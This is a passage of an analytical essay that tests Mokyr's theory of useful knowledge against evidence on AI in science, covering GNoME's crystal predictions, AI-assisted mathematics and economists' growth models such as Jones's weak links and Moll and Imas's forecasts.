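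Chemists have made very few of the crystals. Xinhua reports that experiments have confirmed under 0.2% of them, which would be fewer than about 770 of the 385,000. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's list with the main database of known crystals and found seventeen structures that chemists had recently made. The share is low partly because no laboratory could work through 385,000 recipes in three years, so the success rate among the compounds that chemists attempt is more informative.

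No large trial has tested GNoME's list alone, but several groups have tried to make compounds from similar predictions. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues review the earlier attempts and add their own in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They tried to make 34 three-element compounds from three public databases, not including GNoME, by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues drew partly on GNoME in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), after filtering the candidates for those that looked easiest to make. The best-known attempt used the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose team checked its targets against DeepMind's data.

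| Test | Compounds attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 57 | 36 successes by the team's corrected count; critics found nothing new |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 made, of which 6 were already known |
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 formed as predicted, all new |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | none formed |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 new compounds in a predicted structure, and 1 new structure that differed from the prediction |

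The A-Lab team first reported 41 new compounds. The critics argued that about two-thirds were probably known compounds with mixed atoms, the same problem Cheetham and Seshadri had found in GNoME. In a correction, the team explained that "new" had meant new to its prediction system, and that it had counted partly mixed versions as successes. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a stricter standard, but their failures with arc melting do not prove that the compounds cannot exist, because another method might work.

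Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the exception, the family with 15 successes out of 16, did well because chemists already have a good sense of which of its compounds are stable. If so, prediction works best where the epistemic base is already wide, and less well for unfamiliar chemistry, where new knowledge would be most valuable.

Mokyr's own concept of tightness explains how 2.2 million predictions differ from 2.2 million observations. A list of possible crystals can belong to Ω, but it is not yet tight, because chemists have good reason to hesitate before spending a week in the laboratory on a GNoME entry. By contrast, anyone with a decent telescope could confirm Jupiter's moons in a few nights.

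AI also seems to help less with laboratory work at present. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, according to which researchers use AI a great deal but get less from it at the bench. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports a more encouraging case than GNoME, in which DeepMind and the company Molecule.one invented a new chemical process "near-autonomously" and confirmed it within 31 days. The result is much smaller than GNoME's 2.2 million crystals, but it includes experimental confirmation.

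### A modest forecast

Mokyr is more cautious about AI's effects on the economy than on science. He told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things, and compared the question to asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. When he bought an IBM computer in the early 1980s, he thought of it as a convenient word processor and never imagined watching films on it.

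Mokyr doesn't expect abundance, and says he will be "quite happy" if AI merely keeps society from getting worse. He worries about climate change, government debt and ageing populations, and expects a shortage of workers rather than of jobs. He has given up for now on a political agreement on climate and looks to new technology, such as ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In the Nobel Prize interview, he said that with AI "we have a chance", but added that he was not predicting success.

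Debt and ageing are also the headwinds that Gordon warns about. If AI only offsets them, people will be much better off than without it, but income figures could look similar to those Gordon expects. This makes the two views harder to tell apart than the argument about fruit and ladders suggests.

Mokyr argues that economists designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel, and that it misses most of the benefit of products like GPS and WhatsApp, which cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to supply to one more user. He may be right, but if slow measured growth doesn't count against his view, he needs to name other evidence that could.

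In the printed lecture, Mokyr calls growth "not only sustainable but in fact inevitable if humankind is to cope" with climate change and ageing. The "if" makes this a claim that people need growth. He concedes, when he turns to institutions, that needing growth does not guarantee they will get it.

He also thinks AI investment is "something of a speculative bubble", though he considers this normal for a new technology. He advises moving faster because climate and demographic problems are urgent, and a crash would not change that advice.

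### The fear that institutions will fail

Mokyr says the creation of useful knowledge depends mainly on four conditions. Talented people need rewards for new ideas and protection when those ideas offend. Ideas must compete in an open market that no single body dominates. Inventors and scientists must be free to move wherever they work best. Governments should be neither too controlling nor too absent.

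He believes that Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750. But by his own account, sustained growth came only later, so good institutions alone were not enough.

The rewards for scientists are better now than ever. Before 1900 there were no Nobel prizes and little like today's tenured posts. Mokyr worries more about tolerance for heresy. Most societies have revered the knowledge of their ancestors, and he told Aventine that progress needs people arrogant enough to say that their grandfathers were completely mistaken. He thinks populists threaten that tolerance because their hostility to elites extends to scientists. Hostility to immigrants threatens the free movement that American universities and technology firms have relied on heavily. And social media let false beliefs survive alongside true ones, because people dismiss evidence against what they already think.

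He also fears that institutions will adapt too slowly. They usually caught up with new technology in the past, but technology is now changing faster. He compares a sudden change to the shocks that cause mass extinctions.

One safeguard is that no single government controls world science. Mokyr expects cuts to American research funding to push innovation abroad, "primarily" to China, and to slow it only a little overall. This is hard to reconcile with his Nobel lecture a few weeks later, in which he named Xi Jinping among the rulers whose autocracies are hostile to free research. If China can take the lead under such a government, open debate may matter less to modern innovation than he believes. He could answer that China would be drawing on ideas built up in freer countries, but he does not explore the point. He also calls rivalry between states a "knife-edge problem", because it encouraged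 science for centuries but also led to the First World War.

AI may also affect these conditions. In the Nobel Prize interview, Mokyr asked who will control and regulate it, and predicted that people will find it ever harder to tell fiction from reality. Both concerns bear on the market for ideas, because a few firms could dominate the supply of knowledge, and widespread, convincing falsehoods would make it harder to hold true knowledge tightly.

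## Whether AI widens the knowledge base and speeds growth

The Nobel committee connected Mokyr's theory with AI before he gave his lecture. Its popular summary, the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), suggests in one sentence near the end that AI could "reinforce the feedback between propositional and prescriptive knowledge" and so speed up the growth of useful knowledge. The committee credits Mokyr's work with showing this, but a study of the eighteenth century can at most make it plausible. The summary then lists threats to growth, including market dominance by a few companies and limits on academic freedom.

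In the essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, C. P. Walker argues that AI will make discovery faster, but that the gains will compound only if institutions carry knowledge both ways between researchers and engineers. AI already makes it easy for a battery engineer to use results from chemistry, but what the engineer learns rarely reaches researchers, because firms keep their failures to themselves and researchers earn no credit for corresponding with engineers.

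Walker's example of practice informing theory comes from Toyota. In 2020 its engineers found that solid battery electrolytes were cracking because pores formed at an internal boundary, which no theory had predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revised the theory, which gave the engineers better design rules. This worked because the company, the university and a national laboratory had set up a joint project, and such projects are rare.

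In the two equations from the first section, AI raises b, the link from Ω to λ, but a stays low because there is no return channel from λ to Ω. Raising b alone lifts long-run growth less than proportionately. Walker treats propositional knowledge as something theorists have, which is narrower than Mokyr's meaning. By Mokyr's definition, the Toyota engineers added to Ω as soon as they saw the pores, but the access cost is a problem for everyone outside the firm.

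AI tools may also make surprises harder to recognise. When Watt's engine lost steam, he could check the seals and the fuel before looking for a theoretical explanation. An engineer whose AI-recommended battery material fails can't easily tell a discovery from a bad prediction or a faulty sensor. Walker proposes a reporting system like the one doctors use for unexpected drug reactions, and cites the MELLODDY consortium as evidence that competitors can cooperate. Its ten drug companies improved their models using 2.6 billion confidential data points without pooling the raw data. That is encouraging, but improving members' predictions doesn't necessarily give outside scientists anomalies they can investigate.

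### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether AI adds knowledge that people can build on. Walker describes "Claude's Cycles", a note the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in February 2026 after Anthropic's model Claude Opus solved a graph theory problem he had worked on for years. The model failed 14 times before it found a construction that worked, and Knuth then wrote the formal proof.

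In Mokyr's terms, Claude supplied the construction, and Knuth's proof made it tight. The proof also lowered the access cost, because other mathematicians can see why the construction works and try the idea on another problem. Without it, the construction would have been a little like Jenner's vaccine, which doctors could use but not extend.

Not every AI answer deserves that effort. In March 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its mathematical agent Aletheia had independently solved four open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. But when the company analysed 200 of Aletheia's candidate solutions, it found that 68.5% were fundamentally flawed. Most of the technically correct ones missed the point of the problem, and only 6.5% of the 200 were meaningfully correct.

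Anyone who wants to build on such answers must first find the good ones, which adds to the access cost. Other AI systems may eventually do this sorting, which would make it much easier.

Mathematics is still close to the best case for AI, because a computer can at least check whether a proof is valid. Nobody can verify a predicted crystal that way, which is one reason so few of GNoME's predictions have become tight. Walker points out that developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof, but can't easily reward it for judging what a surprising result means, since experts often disagree. Kosmos, an autonomous research system released in October 2025, was 85% accurate in analysing data and 57.9% accurate in interpreting the results.

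Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that AI could not produce a top-tier mathematics paper by 2030, but wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. AI could become better at interpretation just as fast, but the improvement will be harder to confirm without a checker.

### More papers on fewer topics

Outside mathematics, the best-known evidence on what AI does to the range of research comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, in the *Nature* article *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They compared scientists who use AI methods with scientists who do not. Walker reports the main figures:

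| Measure | Difference associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received | 4.84 times as many |
| Becoming a principal investigator | 1.37 years earlier |
| Range of topics covered collectively | 4.63% smaller |
| Follow-on engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

The individual gains are hard to interpret, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be the first to take up AI. The collective results are more relevant to Mokyr. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data and away from new fields, where data are scarce.

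Walker calls the 4.63% a net narrowing of the scientific frontier. That seems too strong in Mokyr's framework, because Ω is a stock of knowledge, and a fact stays in it when researchers move on. Three times as many papers on a slightly smaller range of topics could still widen the epistemic base of many techniques, if the papers contain something new. Walker doubts that they do, and reports that concentrating on popular problems doesn't help scientists solve them any sooner.

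But narrower topics do weaken the optimistic case in another way, because Mokyr's hope for continued growth rests on new fields opening up. If AI steers talent away from new fields, scientists will learn more about familiar ones while discoveries as fundamental as germ theory are delayed. The 22% fall in engagement may be the worse sign, because knowledge that nobody takes up cannot contribute to the feedback between Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge.

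Other studies that Walker cites have mixed findings. Grant proposals written with more AI help resembled work that the main American science agencies had recently funded. At the National Institutes of Health, such proposals won funding more often and led to more papers, but not to more breakthroughs. However, a study of 2.1 million preprints found that AI-assisted papers cite a wider range of sources. Walker suspects this is just bibliography padding, but has no direct evidence.

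### Research as a product of four stages

A wider knowledge base will speed growth only if research as a whole becomes more productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, set out a model of how AI might bring that about. They do not use Mokyr's terms, and their stock of ideas, A, mixes Ω and λ. In their model

new ideas per period = ω · A · S

where S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. The existing stock appears in the formula because researchers make new ideas by combining old ones. Twenty ideas already allow more than a million combinations, far more than anyone could examine, so the three economists assume that a team can usefully search a number of combinations proportional to A.

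They then split productivity into four stages, ω = α·β·γ·δ:

- α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period.
- β measures how well it finds a promising idea among the combinations.
- γ is the chance that a design works when the team tests it.
- δ is the number of tests each scientist can run.

In an example with invented numbers, a team looking for drugs has a question half the time (α = 0.5) and finds an idea for one question in five (β·A = 0.2). One test in a hundred succeeds, and each scientist runs 50 tests a year. Output per scientist is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years. AI then makes the designs five times as good, but the molecules it proposes are unfamiliar and take longer to make.

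| Case | Tests that succeed | Tests per scientist | Successes per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 50 | 0.05 |
| Better designs, same testing | 5% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Better designs, slower testing | 5% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Better designs, much slower testing | 5% | 10 | 0.05 |

In the last row, losses in the laboratory cancel all the gains from the computer. Real cases are probably less extreme, but work does seem to pile up at the testing stage. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions. In medicine, clinical trials and regulation limit δ however good the designs are.

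Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate of ideas, ω·S, so doubling ω doubles growth for as long as the improvement lasts. Agrawal and colleagues would regard a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% as transformational. But they also cite Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found research productivity falling in one field after another, which fits the rising cost of drugs. If ω fell by 5% a year, the gain from a single doubling would be gone in about fourteen years, so AI would have to keep improving research to sustain the faster growth.

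In March 2026, the three economists assumed that human judgment would stay essential at every stage for perhaps ten years. That assumption already looks less likely to hold for mathematics than for medicine.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects less because of the historical record. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and several of them were general purpose technologies that also made research more productive, but none of them changed the long-run rate. Jones makes this point in an article for the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor quotes the article at length in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

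This counts against the expectation that a new instrument will speed up growth, although Mokyr could reply that growth would have slowed without the new instruments.

Jones explains the steady rate by weak links, meaning tasks that improve slowly and hold back total output when tasks depend on one another. For example, a failed rubber ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however good the other parts were. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

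Weak links limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose cognitive work accounts for a third of the cost of everything the economy makes, and AI brings that cost to zero. The other two-thirds remain, so the same resources can produce 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much. Agrawal and colleagues report Jones's result that fully automating cognitive work, a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The same calculation for software, about 2% of the economy, gives a gain of about 2%.

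Conversable Economist reports a different calculation from the published article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by just 19%. The two results are compatible if Jones assumed different degrees of substitution. Economists measure how easily one task can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When a share s of tasks becomes free and σ is below one, output rises by a factor of

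(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The sum for cognitive work corresponds to σ = 0.5. An elasticity of 0.2 gives 19% when half of the tasks are free.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if a third of tasks become free | Gain if half become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | about 400% | 1,500% |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly. As σ approaches one, the gain grows without limit. Agrawal and colleagues multiply their four research stages together, which amounts to setting σ at one. In their model, slow testing can cancel a gain in design but does not put a ceiling on research, as it would with weak links. Their discussion of bottlenecks is closer to Jones than their formula is.

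Jones and Tonetti estimated the effect from historical data, in a model where machines gradually take over the production of ideas as well as goods. In the model, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year up to 2040 and 0.7 points a year over the following twenty years, a change so gradual that people might take decades to notice it.

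The result depends on how fast automation proceeds, and its main estimates come from a period without anything like today's AI. In the model's fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents a rival model, GATE, in which AI sets off a surge in growth more easily than expected.

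Part of this disagreement is about timing. A 50% gain adds one percentage point to annual growth if it is spread over forty years. If it is spread over five, it adds more than eight points a year, but only for those five years. Someone who accepts all of Jones's arithmetic can therefore still expect a few years of extraordinary growth if AI takes over cognitive work quickly.

### How large an acceleration?

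People who expect explosive growth from AI often appeal to the Industrial Revolution, which Mokyr studies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make growth ten times faster, as the Industrial Revolution did. Mokyr's own figures imply that growth rose roughly eight- to tenfold in that earlier period.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the Industrial Revolution is a misleading precedent. British income per head grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, about fifteen times as fast. But a tenfold increase from 0.07% is only 0.7%, and Clancy shows that single years of such growth were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution because incomes fluctuated so much. A tenfold increase from today's rate would mean growth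 of around 20% a year, far outside ordinary experience.

He therefore measures the old acceleration against the normal year-to-year variation in growth and applies the same relative change to today's leading economies, which gives growth of about 2.8% a year.

That is a sensible correction to the multiplication, but yearly variation may be the wrong measure. Mokyr wants to explain unbroken decades of good years, which were rare in medieval England even though single good years were common. Compared with the variation in fifty-year averages, the Industrial Revolution would look much more exceptional. Clancy's figure also estimates only how much growth would rise if history repeated itself on his scale, not what AI can do.

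Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest a higher figure of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. They are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but still regard growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely. They advise people to think about how rich they expect to be before predicting a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in fifteen years, and 16.6% multiplies it by ten. Many people who would predict 16.6% growth might hesitate to predict that incomes will rise tenfold.

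They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending on the goods that machines make, instead of shifting their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials. Firms must invest, and somebody must buy the output. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of value. And AI must automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 17% of the time, although meeting one would probably make some of the others more likely.

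Only the last condition concerns Mokyr's feedback loop. Even a very strong exchange between science and technique could therefore leave growth in single digits if the rest of the economy responded slowly. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) similarly complains that nearly all economists making forecasts ask how much more AI will let people produce and seldom ask what the extra output will be for. It cites scenarios from Anthropic with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, the last with 12% unemployment.

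Moll and Imas have bet money that US income per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If growth reached 10%, five times the historical rate, they could still win the bet but would be wrong about 4–5%.
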